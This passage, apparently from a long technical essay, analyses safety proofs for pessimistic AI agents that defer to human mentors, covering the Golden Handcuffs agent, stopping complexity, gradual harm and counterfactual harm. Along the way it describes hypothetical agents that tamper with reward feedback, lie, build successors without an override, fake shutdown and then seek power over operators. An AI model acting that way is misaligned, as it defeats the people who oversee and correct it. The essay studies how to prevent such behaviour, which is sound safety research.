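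Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) keeps a mentor but drops Bayesian inference because it requires so much computation. It instead assumes local generalisation, roughly that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. AIXI Labs, a new AI safety organisation that cites Cohen's guarantees as a main inspiration, wants to develop conservative versions of AIXI and apply the most promising methods to agents built on language models. Its founders think success is plausible only if superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy. A reader who commented on their announcement doubted that the usual training methods lead to anything like AIXI.

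### Avoiding an event that nobody has defined

In a 2020 post about the agent he designed with Hutter, Cohen gives "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of an event worth avoiding. He argues that designers don't have to define this event formally, and need only an upper bound on its computational complexity. Because the event involves a prediction, the bound has to cover the computing time needed to predict the deaths, which may be more than the time needed to recognise them afterwards.

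The claim is right about what designers can leave out, but a bound on running time only shows that the twin is in the class. To choose β, designers also need a lower limit on the twin's prior weight. They might get one by assuming that a program no larger than some existing neural network could do the test, but the guaranteed weight would then be so small that β would have to be almost 1. Cohen acknowledges in the post that β has to rise as E becomes less simple.

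He also questions how useful the agent would be at a β high enough to make anyone confident it is safe. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, raises the same problem in a comment. He likes the idea of assuming the worst in new situations, but is unsure whether any method that ignores what people value can rule out all catastrophes and still replace other AI techniques.

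Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent can still be skilled. An agent with β = 0.99 should be able to exploit any pattern that it is more than 99 per cent sure of, and they suspect that people very often overlook patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real. This is plausible for β = 0.99, but the bypass valve example used β = 0.99999999999, and few patterns in a pipe network are certain to one part in a hundred billion. Cohen and Hutter also mention an earlier experiment by Chris Gaskett in which extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good.

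### Lying and tampering with feedback

Some dangers may need much less pessimism. Suppose an operator types in the rewards for an advanced agent, and two world-models explain those rewards equally well. In one, the reward depends on how satisfied the operator is, and in the other it depends on which keys somebody presses. An agent that maximises average reward has a reason to seize the keyboard, at least to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models expects little reward from seizing it, because the operator would not be satisfied. Since both models fit the data well, a moderate β may be enough to include them. Cohen and Hutter present this as motivation and do not claim to have settled the question.

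Cohen develops the argument in a later essay, *Safety cases for Pessimism*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. He proposes replacing the ranked list of models with an adversary, a world-model trained to predict low rewards for the agent while still predicting past observations and rewards nearly as well as the best available model. The agent then learns to act inside the adversary's world. Allowing a larger gap in accuracy between the adversary and the best model makes the agent more pessimistic, much as a higher β does.

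To prevent lying, designers supply training data in which every lie received the lowest possible reward. The data fit both a world where all lies are punished and one where only the lies people recognise are punished. The adversary can adopt the first even if the second is more likely. If the agent then tries subtle lies that no human has encountered, it finds them punished in the adversary's world. Cohen makes the same argument about tampering with feedback. Even if the agent has seen only failed tampering punished, the adversary can adopt a world where successful tampering is punished too.

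This goes further than Theorem 11 in one respect, because lies have precedents. A model that predicts punishment for every lie can stay within the allowance after any number of lies, as long as each one was punished. The argument therefore depends heavily on the graders. Cohen thinks it easy enough to provide suitable data, but if a grader misses a clever lie and rewards it, this model makes a wrong prediction and may no longer fit within the allowance. The adversary may also be penalized for complex models, and a model that distinguishes every lie from every truth might incur a larger penalty than one that tracks what graders notice.

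The adversary may find a plausible bad ending for every action, leaving the agent unable to act. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) accepts a similar drawback when it applies pessimism to imitation. It keeps an agent close to a cautious model of a trusted person, on the principle "Don't do anything I might never do", and allows the agent to refuse to pick an action.

Cohen raises this objection and gives several replies. More training data can force the adversary to accept that some courses of action have turned out fine. The 2020 proof shows that a pessimistic agent with a mentor eventually does at least as well as the mentor. And an agent that is too cautious to be useful has failed without causing a catastrophe. These replies are good if the city can wait. But the 2020 proof doesn't limit how long the agent can take to become useful, and an agent that leaves every decision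 to the engineer saves the city no work in the meantime.

He also suggests being pessimistic only about chosen questions. An agent could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, but remain neutral about whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This would probably make the agent far more useful, but its designers would have to choose the questions and collect examples of each, and the pessimism would not protect against harms they had failed to include.

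## Proofs that cover every event with a short description

Cohen and Hutter's theorem needs a separate β for each event. Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent, described in April 2026, has a single setting, L, that covers every event up to a certain description length. The name comes from the business term for pay so generous that an employee won't risk leaving.

### An agent with a lot to lose

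Rewards in the true world lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world-models allow rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. The agent only has to believe that it could receive −L, and it never actually does.

Like AIXI, the agent uses the universal prior and rates each plan by its average value over all the models. A plan's value is a weighted average of the rewards it leads to, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, for some γ just below 1, so values lie between −L and 1. If the best plan has a value of −1 or lower, the agent defers to a mentor. Rewards in the true world are never below 0, so a value that low means the agent gives non-negligible weight to worlds that are about to become much worse than anything it has seen.

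Let L be 1,000, and suppose a familiar valve setting has a value of 0.8. A new setting would be worth 0.95 if nothing went wrong, but the agent sees a 1 in 2,000 chance that it leads to −1,000 from then on. That risk lowers its value to about 0.45, so the agent keeps the familiar setting. If every setting carried a 1 in 500 chance of −1,000, the best plan would be worth about −1.05, and the engineer would take over.

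Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. In the version that Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, a mentor's spell of control begins at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. If the agent acts once an hour and γ is 0.99, these spells alone put a mentor in control about 88 per cent of the time after a year, and about 70 per cent after a century. The share eventually falls towards zero. Designers could choose shorter spells, but the performance proof assumes spells of this length.

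### Describing a moment

The safety proof depends on the length of the shortest program that can pick out a given moment in the agent's history. *Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016) introduced this measure to study when a prediction rule's error is excusable. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains it with a driver who needs to know which exit to take on a long road. "The 4,096th exit" takes about 12 bits. "The first exit after the first bridge" takes the same few bits however far away the bridge is. "The last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because the driver would need to know about the bridge before reaching it.

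The stopping complexity of a history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the start and halts exactly at its end, without looking at what comes next. A program that halts when UNTREATED first happens is only slightly longer than the test for UNTREATED, whether that happens on the agent's third day or in its thirtieth year. The shortest description of an ordinary hour in the thirtieth year may be its number, which takes about 18 bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. UNTREATED may take a few hundred bits, so the ordinary hour is simpler by this measure.

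The stopping probability of a history h, written M_stop(h), is the chance that a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses halts exactly at the end of h. Each program of ℓ bits that does so contributes 2^(−ℓ), so M_stop(h) is at least 2^(−k), where k is the stopping complexity of h, the length of the shortest such program. It can be larger, because many longer programs may halt at the same place. Vovk and Pavlovic include a proof by Alexander Shen that, for their closely related measures, the difference in bits is not bounded by any constant. Ebtekar and Cohen state their theorem in terms of M_stop(h), which makes it slightly stronger than a version based on the shortest program.

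### Theorem 5

Let ha be the history h with the action a added. For some constant C′, Theorem 5 gives two guarantees:

> If M_stop(h) ≥ C′/(L + 1), the agent yields to a mentor at h. Whenever the agent acts for itself, it picks an action a with M_stop(ha) < C′/(L + 1).

The proof treats the agent's prior as a computer running an endless program of coin tosses, so each possible sequence of tosses is a possible world. Some of these programs begin with a fixed instruction, i, that splits the remaining tosses into two programs, p and q. Program p is an ordinary world-model that produces observations and rewards, and program q reads the history as it grows. The agent receives p's output while q is running, but if q halts, every reward from then on is −L. This is the twin-world argument with a random stopping program replacing the test for a chosen event.

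A program generated by coin tosses begins with i with probability 2^(−|i|), where |i| is the length of i in bits. If it does, p is as likely to match the history so far as an ordinary random program is. The tosses that make up q are independent of those that make up p, so q still halts exactly at h with probability M_stop(h). At h, the agent must therefore give a probability of at least 2^(−|i|) × M_stop(h) to receiving −L forever, however much good experience it has had.

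Call that probability P. Any plan is worth −L if the bad outcome happens and at most 1 if it doesn't, so the best plan is worth at most

> (1 − P) − L × P = 1 − (L + 1) × P.

This is −1 or lower if P is at least 2/(L + 1), which is guaranteed when M_stop(h) is at least 2^(|i|+1)/(L + 1). Setting C′ to 2^(|i|+1) therefore proves the first guarantee. The same calculation shows that an action leading to a moment with a high stopping probability is worth −1 or less. If the agent is acting for itself, its best plan is worth more than −1, so it must have chosen a different action.

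The first guarantee also applies to events the agent didn't cause. If a water main bursts for the first time, and the burst has a short enough test, the engineer takes over before the agent's next action.

### From moments to events

A test for an event E needs only a short addition to become a stopping program, which runs the test on each new stretch of history and halts at the nth yes. Its length is K(E), plus about log n + 2 log log(n + 1) bits for the number n, plus a constant. Combining this with Theorem 5 gives Corollary 6. If the agent's own action triggers E for the nth time, then

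> n × log²(n + 1) > L × 2^(−K(E) − C),

where the logarithms are to base 2 and the constant C is the same for every event. When n is 1, the left side is also 1, so the agent cannot be the first to trigger E if

> L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C).

One value of L therefore covers every event with K(E) up to log L − C. The result holds on every history, so it has no probability of failure. The proof doesn't refer to the true world, so the true world doesn't have to be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter's Theorem 11 has none of these advantages.

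If the mentors are short programs, unlike the engineer on duty, E can be the event that the agent takes an action no mentor would ever take. Ebtekar and Cohen compare the resulting guarantee to the main result of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

### What each bit costs

Each added bit of K(E) doubles the L that Corollary 6 requires. L exists only in the agent's beliefs, so a large L costs no money, but it makes the agent more cautious.

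Nobody seems to have estimated the constant C, which includes the length of i. On a computer with no built-in way of running one program inside another, i has to contain an interpreter for the computer's own language. Tromp's interpreter for the lambda calculus, written in the lambda calculus itself, is 210 bits long. The table shows the required L for C = 0 and for C = 210. The last column gives the number of steps that must pass before the agent can act for itself. This number does not depend on C, and I derive it below.

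| K(E) | Smallest L if C = 0 | Smallest L if C = 210 | Steps before the agent can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 1.7 × 10^69 | 37 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 2.1 × 10^93 | 2 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^301 | 1.8 × 10^364 | 1 × 10^292 |

A thousand bits is 125 characters of text, about a line and a half of code. If a test had to include its own 1.6-trillion-bit neural network, L would have about 480 billion digits.

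Without knowing C, designers can't tell which events a given L covers. An L of 2^100 covers events of up to 100 bits if C is 0, but the corollary guarantees nothing if C is 210. Designers could choose a language in which i is a very short instruction, but changing the language also changes K(E).

The last column of the table comes from applying Corollary 6 to a trivial event, "the agent or a mentor has just taken an action". This event happens at every step, so at step t it happens for the tth time. If its test takes a bits, the agent can act for itself at step t only if

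> t × log²(t + 1) > L × 2^(−a − C).

With L set to 2^(K(E)+C), the right side becomes 2^(K(E)−a), and C cancels out. The table assumes that a is 10.

The reason is that after t good steps, the agent still can't rule out that the world turns bad at the next one. The universal prior gives this a probability of very roughly 1/t, because the step's number is so easy to describe. If L is much larger than t, this small chance of −L is enough to make the agent yield. If a water agent acts once an hour, the engineer has to run the network for the first nine months to cover an event 20 bits more complex than the trivial one, and for about 270 years to cover one 30 bits more complex. A system that took a million actions a second could cover an event about 55 bits more complex than the trivial one after a year with its mentor, but UNTREATED probably needs more bits than that.

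So within any realistic lifetime, the ideal agent probably can't both have a guarantee against UNTREATED and act for itself. This seems to me a worse problem than the size of L. A prior that gives less weight to worlds that change at an arbitrary hour might shorten the wait, but it would need a new safety proof.

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove a limit in the other direction. If the true world never pays a negative reward, the expected number of times the agent yields for safety is at most

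> L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world. A value of −1 or lower requires the agent to give negative rewards a probability of at least 1/L, averaged over the steps ahead. Each time the feared loss fails to arrive, the models that predicted it lose weight to the true world, and they have only a limited amount to lose. With γ = 0.99, a true world of 1,000 bits and L = 2^20, the limit is about 73 billion handovers, or 8.3 million years of hourly decisions. The actual number may be far smaller. Both limits grow roughly in proportion to L, so a very long wait is a real feature of the ideal agent and not just a weakness of the proof.

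The performance guarantee takes even longer to become informative. Ebtekar and Cohen bound the agent's regret, which measures how much less reward it can expect to collect than its best mentor would. They define it as the sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps. Each shortfall is at most 1, so the sum can't exceed T, and a bound is informative only if it is below T. One term of their bound is 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3), which is below T only when T is more than 216(L + 1)^6. Each added bit of coverage multiplies that number of steps by about 64. For L = 2^20, it is about 3 × 10^38.

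Even with L = 10, the bound is uninformative for the first 43,000 years of hourly decisions. This is probably due more to a loose proof than to a bad agent, since no one has measured how such an agent performs.

### When the event happens again

The left side of Corollary 6 grows with n, so each occurrence of an event weakens the protection against the next. By then, the worlds in which the first occurrence led to −L have made a wrong prediction. That leaves worlds in which a later occurrence, such as the second or the fortieth, leads to −L, and these take more bits to describe.

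If the limit exceeds K(E) by 10 bits, the agent cannot cause any of the first 37 occurrences. With 20 bits, the number is about 6,500, and with 30 bits, about 2.4 million. If untreated water has entered the mains once a day during repairs, a 20-bit margin lasts about 18 years. Earlier occurrences count whether the agent, the engineer or a broken valve caused them. Protecting ten times as many occurrences also requires an L more than ten times as large, and the agent must wait correspondingly longer before it can act.

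Theorem 5 can also protect only a limited number of moments. A program can halt at only one point along a given history, so the stopping probabilities of all the moments in that history add up to less than 1, and at most (L + 1)/C′ of them can reach C′/(L + 1). If L is smaller than C′ − 1, the theorem protects no moments. Andreev and colleagues prove a matching limit for description lengths, showing that fewer than 2^n moments in any sequence have a stopping complexity below n.

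Only moments that occur count towards this total. An action that the agent declines belongs to a different possible history, so the agent can decline to open the bypass valve every hour forever without using any of the allowance. Harmless moments do use the allowance, and the first hours of operation use a large part of it because small numbers are easy to describe. Much later, the agent may yield again at an hour with an unusually simple number, such as hour 2^60, even though nothing is happening in the network.

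### What the handcuffs don't hold

To make the agent block less harmless novelty, Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe. Part of the problem would then be writing a safety specification for the mentor. In a March talk, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) said that pessimism, imitating humans and planning only for the short term could each keep an advanced agent from seizing control of its reward, but that all of them seem to make it less capable. He concluded that countries would need to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom.

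Mentors can also still inherit bad situations, because the agent can drain a reservoir through a series of actions that are each too ordinary to trigger the override.

The agent might also build a successor that lacks its constraints, and a mentor who then takes over from the original agent may have no power over the new one. "The agent has started another program" has a short test, so the corollary could cover the first such action. But once an engineer uploads routine software to a pumping station, the event has a precedent and the corollary no longer covers it. A narrower event would be that the uploaded program is an agent with no override, but that depends on what the program would do, which no test can decide in general.

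The agent plans as if it would never have to hand over control, so its plans include no attempt to prevent the handover. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this to an older proposal in which an agent plans as if its shutdown button did nothing. Such an agent might learn that operators scrap machines that ignore the button, and decide to pretend to shut down when somebody presses it. Since pretending loses reward, it could then seek power over the operators to stop them from pressing the button. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their agent to be more robust because its own estimates trigger the handover, but they have not proved this.

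### Replacing the ideal predictor

No program can compute the agent's beliefs, or even decide in general whether the agent's value has fallen to −1. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can stand in for the ideal predictor, and they call for experiments on the trade-off between safety and performance. By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published such an experiment or a working computable version of the agent.

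*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026), the closest theoretical follow-up, examines how replacing the ideal predictor with a learned one affects the decision to yield. Its setting is simpler than Ebtekar and Cohen's, with a fixed number of steps. Let b be the largest possible difference between the probabilities the two predictors assign to the same set of futures. Their values can then differ by as much as (L + 1) × b, so the decision to yield is certain to be the same under both only if the ideal value differs from the threshold by more than this amount plus a margin for planning errors.

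Suwandi also gives a cautious rule that raises the threshold by (L + 1) × b, so that the agent never misses a handover the ideal agent would make. With a threshold of −1, b must be below 2/(L + 1). Otherwise the raised threshold is at least 1, the highest possible value, and the agent always yields. For L = 2^20, b must be below about two in a million. In Suwandi's bounds, b depends on the square root of the training error, so each added bit of coverage requires the training error to fall to a quarter.

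Training does very little to make a predictor that accurate about rare disasters. Suppose L = 2^20 and, at some moment, the ideal predictor assigns a probability of two in a million to receiving −L forever. The best plan is then worth about −1.1, so the agent yields. If a learned predictor makes this probability a thousand times too small, the same plan appears to be worth about 0.998 and the agent carries on. The learned predictor's extra prediction error, which training minimises, is only about 17 millionths of a bit. Since −L never occurs in the true world, training on ordinary operating data would push the predicted probability towards zero.

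The error can also concentrate in unusual situations. If a history has probability p in training, the prediction error after it can be 1/p times the average error for a whole run. Suwandi proves that this factor is unavoidable, and there is no bound for histories that never occur in training. An unprecedented event leads to such a history unless the designers simulate it.

Even if a learned agent and the ideal agent agreed perfectly about when to yield, their results could differ. In one of Suwandi's examples, there are two equally likely worlds and two actions. The first action has a reward of 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, and the second action has the reverse. The ideal agent values both at 0.5 and breaks the tie by choosing the first. The learned agent's predictor slightly overrates the second, so that agent chooses the second. Neither agent yields, but if the first world is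 the true one, the ideal agent always succeeds and the learned one always fails, however small the training error. The example is consistent with Corollary 6, which concerns the ideal agent, but it means that a practical version would need its own proof about the actions taken between handovers.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests a related form of caution in language models. Its system generates several answers and picks the one that a reward model scores highest, but it first lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers to discourage those that exploit the reward model's mistakes. A second network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features, and an answer counts as unfamiliar if this network's error is large. The method did far worse at every penalty strength tested when the features came from a randomly initialised network instead. Which answers count as unfamiliar therefore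 depends on the features used to describe them, much as K(E) depends on the choice of language.

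## Harm that builds up without a first bad step

The guarantees of Cohen and Hutter and of Ebtekar and Cohen both take effect at the moment when an event is about to happen for the first time. A harm that builds up over a thousand steps, each hardly different from the last, may have no obvious moment of that kind. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) call the habit of underestimating such harms "trajectory neglect". They warn that an assistant may be unsafe for sustained use even if a sample of its outputs contains no unacceptable answer. Safety proofs may also miss harms of this kind.

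### Bad prefixes

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs. A property P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P,

> there is some i such that the first i states of σ, followed by any continuation at all, give a run outside P.

Every violation of a safety property has a finite beginning after which no later event can make the run satisfy the property. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls this beginning a bad prefix. If the property is that the bypass valve never opens while chlorine is low, the shortest bad prefix ends at the hour when the valve first opens with chlorine low. Even if engineers then flush the pipes and nobody is harmed, the run still violates the property.

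For any decidable event E, "E never happens" is a safety property, and its shortest bad prefixes are the histories on which the test for E first returns yes. "People eventually regain control of the network" is instead what Alpern and Schneider call a liveness property. No finite history violates it, because people might still regain control later. A promise about events therefore can't guarantee this condition unless the condition has a deadline, such as twenty years.

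The last step of a bad prefix may look harmless by itself. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a software agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and then sends an email. Each action is safe alone, but together they leak data. A monitor that judges one action at a time misses the leak, while a test on the whole history catches it easily. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use a very similar rule as an example of a safety property. Their rule, that a system may not write to the network after reading a file, needs only a few lines of code.

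Gradual harm is harder to deal with, because no single action stands out even to someone who can see the whole history. *StepSafe* (2026) requires annotators who label an agent's run as unsafe to give the number of the first unsafe action. When harm builds up over a thousand nearly identical steps, any number would be arbitrary.

### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), first published in 1990, the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a man who wears a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel any difference between adjacent settings. Once a week he may advance the dial by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it back. He seems to have a good reason to advance every week. After 1,000 weeks he would have $10 million and be in such pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0.

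The sorites paradox has the same structure. If taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap.

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that Quinn's description contradicts itself. Suppose the wearer keeps a record of how each setting feels. She might report no discomfort 82 per cent of the time and slight discomfort 18 per cent of the time at setting 10, and 81 and 19 per cent at setting 11. Two settings feel the same if their figures are identical. If every adjacent pair felt the same, setting 1,000 would feel the same as setting 0, but it doesn't. At least one step must therefore change how she feels, even if she would miss the change when comparing only two settings. They compare her to a meter that registers only whole kilovolts, whose reading must at some point jump from 0 to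 1 if the voltage keeps rising by tiny amounts.

Like this meter, a test on histories that returns no at setting 0 and yes at setting 1,000 has a first setting at which it returns yes. So even when a harm is vague, any event used to define it has a first moment, though people may have no reason to choose one cut-off over the next. A complexity-bounded guarantee doesn't require them to choose, because "the dial has passed 400" and "the dial has passed 401" both have short descriptions.

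Voorhoeve and Binmore also discuss a version in which each step adds a tiny but real amount of pain. The wearer treats adjacent levels of pain as similar, ignores the difference and decides on the money alone. A supervisor makes the same mistake when approving each of an agent's steps by comparing it with the previous one. A test that covers the whole history can compare the current state with the starting state.

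### One threshold or ninety-nine

Suppose an index of human control measures the percentage of the water network's decisions that an operator can still overrule. The index starts at 100, and a program can compute it from the actions taken so far. Each step the agent takes lowers the index by 0.1 per cent of its current value, so after n steps it is 100 × 0.999^n.

"The index is below 50" is a short predicate if the index is simple, but it becomes true very late, at step 693. A guarantee that covers this event stops the agent from taking that step but allows the 692 steps before it, which bring the index down to 50.04.

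Designers might instead choose a threshold of 99, which stops the agent after ten steps, but this protection is easily lost. If an engineer automates some pumps during a flood and the index slips to 97.3, falling below 99 now has a precedent, and the threshold no longer protects anything.

A series of thresholds avoids both problems:

```
event BELOW(m, history):
    return yes if control_index(history) is below m
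       and was never below m before
```

Each whole number m from 1 to 99 sets a separate threshold, and crossing it is a separate event. Storing m takes a fixed seven bits, so if the rest of the test takes 300 bits, the test for each crossing takes at most about 307. An agent whose limit is 307 bits can't be the first to cross any of the 99 thresholds, even if nobody has written any of them down. After the flood, the thresholds at 99 and 98 have been crossed, but the one at 97 has not. The agent can lower the value only as far as the next threshold. Three more bits would make the gaps between thresholds ten times smaller.

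Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on repeated events gives a similar result with a single event, "the index has just fallen below another whole number for the first time". Describing the 99th occurrence of this event takes at most about 12 bits more than describing the event itself.

The pessimistic agent's failure probability in Theorem 11 applies to all the rungs together, so designers only have to choose β for the twin with the least weight.

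Even seven extra bits multiply the Golden Handcuffs agent's L by 128. If the test without m is 20 bits more complex than the trivial event that somebody has just acted, the ladder lengthens the engineer's time in charge before the agent can act for itself from about nine months to about 44 years.

The guarantee also covers the rungs of every other index with a short enough description. For example, rungs on an index of what operators can see would block an agent that left the right to overrule intact but gradually hid the readings from operators. But the ladder also blocks gradual improvements, such as a steady fall in leaks.

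The proofs can still cover a harm that is gradual. A single threshold reacts late to such a harm, but a ladder of thresholds removes most of the delay and adds only a few bits of complexity. The ladder fails if the harm has no simple index, which is a problem of complexity and would be just as serious if the harm were sudden. It also fails if the mentor crosses the thresholds first, as people do whenever they delegate another decision.

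A smaller gap appears if the index depends on readings and not on actions. The agent can then push the index past a rung before the test returns yes. When the engineer takes over, the index is already past the rung, so any action the engineer takes sets the precedent.

### Look-ahead events

It would be better to stop the agent at the action that makes a later harm likely. In his 2020 post, Cohen points out that taking an action with at least a probability p of leading to E later is also an event. It happens as soon as the agent acts, so Theorem 11 applies to it if its test is fast enough. For a district that runs dry, such a look-ahead event might be:

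```
event DRY_SOON(history):
    use a model of the network to find the chance that
       DRY_DISTRICT happens in the next 168 hours
    return yes if the chance is at least 10 per cent
```

The look-ahead test can return yes when the agent drains the reservoir, days before any tap runs dry, because its result depends only on how likely each continuation is. The history at that point is not a bad prefix for the property that no district ever runs dry, because Alpern and Schneider's definition allows any continuation, including one where the reservoir refills overnight.

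The test needs a fixed horizon, here 168 hours, because no program can decide in general whether something will ever happen. It also needs an assumption about who acts during that time. If it assumes the engineer is in control, it returns yes when a district is likely to run dry even if the agent hands over control immediately. The chance of a dry district may rise slowly from one per cent to nine, but a series of increasing values for p handles this as before.

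DRY_SOON has to contain DRY_DISTRICT, a few bits for the horizon and the probability, and a description of how the world works, which accounts for most of the added length. If that description takes 1,000 bits, the L in Ebtekar and Cohen's corollary has to be about 10^301 times larger. The added length may be much smaller for Cohen and Hutter's agent if its prior depends on program length, because the twin world already contains a program for the true world, and the test can call that program instead of including a second copy.

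For their agent, running time is the bigger obstacle. A world-model may take up to f(t) time to produce t hours of readings, while the test must finish within f(t)/t. Just replaying the record to find the network's current state could take too long. The test must then examine possible futures, and with 100 possible readings an hour, a single day has 10^48 possible futures even if every action is known in advance. Random sampling would be much quicker, but it would only estimate the chance of harm. Designers may therefore have to test instead for a simple event that usually comes before the harm, such as the reservoir falling below a third of its capacity.

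### The coin-flip mentor

Cohen and Hutter's Theorem 15 shows that an agent can remain distinguishable from its mentor even as β approaches 1. In their example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. At any level of pessimism, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half with probability 1.

The proof starts from the mentor's average reward, which is 3/4. The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, so the value of its choices must approach 3/4 or more. Suppose the agent chooses tails and, counting from there, heads never takes the lead. Since earlier rewards count for more, the best such sequence is tails, heads, tails, heads and so on. Its value is

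> 1/2 + γ / (2(1 + γ)),

which is always below 3/4. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.7487. Heads must therefore take the lead within a fixed number of steps, which is 734 for this γ, and the same argument applies the next time the agent chooses tails. Over the long run, this makes the share of heads at least 50.07 per cent.

This minimum drift is tiny, and the real one may be much larger. Even at the minimum, an observer who starts with even odds between a fair coin and one that lands heads 50.07 per cent of the time would become 99 per cent certain of the bias after about five million choices. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have only about a one per cent chance of ever becoming that certain.

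The observer becoming 99 per cent certain is itself an event, and testing for it only requires counting the coin flips that land heads. If that test fits the time limit, Theorem 11 implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause the event. But Theorem 15 implies that the event happens with probability 1 if the bias the observer suspects is small enough. Both can be true only if the mentor usually takes the step that triggers the event.

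To make the arithmetic easier to follow, suppose the observer suspects a larger bias and is deciding whether the coin is fair or lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Each heads multiplies the odds of a bias by 1.2, and each tails multiplies them by 0.8. If the agent chooses heads 25 times in a row, the odds reach about 95 to 1. One more heads would take them past 99 to 1, so the agent now chooses tails or hands over to the mentor. If the mentor then flips the coin as usual, there is an even chance that it lands heads and the event happens, even though the agent has kept to its guarantee.

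The same thing can happen on the ladder. The agent lowers the index of human control from 100 to just above 99 and stops. Later the engineer automates one more pump for a good reason, and the index falls to 98.9. This sets a precedent for crossing the rung at 99, so the agent can take nine more steps before it reaches the next rung. If this happens at every rung, halving human control takes 693 steps, of which the engineer takes 50 and the agent takes 643. Cohen and Hutter trust mentors partly because a person is unlikely to cause a complicated failure by accident without help, but here the agent takes most of the steps.

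An engineer who watches the index and refuses to cross any rung can prevent this. Without such an engineer, designers could try to cover the event "the agent's own actions have lowered the index by one point". They would have to add who chose each action to the observations, because the histories in both proofs list only the actions. Even then, that information would arrive one step late.

### Harms that need a second history

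Some conditions can't be checked on a single run of a system, however long it is. Clarkson and Schneider call them hyperproperties. They represent a system by the set of all its possible runs, and a hyperproperty is a condition on that set. For example, requiring the mean response time over all runs to be below one second is a hyperproperty, because a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast enough. If the mean had to be below one second within each run, that would be an ordinary property, because each run could be checked separately.

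Many secrecy rules are of this kind. For example, noninterference requires that commands from users with a high security clearance make no difference to what users with a low clearance see. Checking whether a run complies requires knowing whether the system could also produce a run without those commands that looks the same to the low-clearance users.

Clarkson and Schneider extend the idea of a bad prefix from one finite run to a finite set of them. They prove that if k runs are always enough to expose a violation, the hyperproperty is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. This is useful when engineers can reset the software and run it again, but the water agent acts in a single city, whose history can't be rerun.

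Harm often depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted definition, by which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both treatments have an 80 per cent recovery rate, but only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without it, and it does this to one in ten of those treated.

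If the record shows only who received which treatment and who died, no test on it can pick out the patients who were killed by the treatment and would otherwise have lived, however much data there is. A world-model in the safety proofs gives the chance of each observation after each action. On this record those chances are the same for both treatments, so the agent models them as the same world. The guarantee can cover the event "the patient died after treatment", but "the treatment killed a patient who would have lived" isn't an event on these histories. It might become one if the record included more, such as autopsies.

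A test could instead include its own causal model and calculate what would have happened otherwise. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (2024) does something similar for systems with a known model. It counts one property of a run as the cause of another if the effect is absent from all the closest runs that lack the cause, and a program can check this. For a city or a patient, the test would have to include a description of the world, as a look-ahead event does. Its designers would also have to trust parts of the model that the agent's record can't confirm.

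They would also have to choose the alternative to compare an action with. Richens and colleagues use a default, which might be a placebo when judging a new drug or standard care when judging a negligent doctor. Changing the default can change whether the action counts as harmful. There may also be several alternatives, with no reason to call any one of them the closest to what happened. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) shows that a counterfactual statement can then be true if it must hold in only one of them, but false if it must hold in all of them.

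Li and colleagues note that if a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, responding to it, or both. One user's record isn't enough to determine which. But if a single history covers 10,000 people, and a randomly chosen half go without the assistant, a short test can compare the two groups' average isolation. This would detect an assistant that makes people more isolated on average, but it would miss one that helps most people and badly harms a few, just as comparing average recovery rates can't distinguish treatment 2 from treatment 1.

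## Slow manipulation by an adviser

An assistant that leaves its users more isolated isn't necessarily manipulating them. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is even between people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, build their account on four criteria:

- incentive: changing people's beliefs or behaviour would raise the system's reward in training;
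- intent: the system acts as if it had planned the change to serve some objective;
- covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them;
- harm: the change leaves them worse off.

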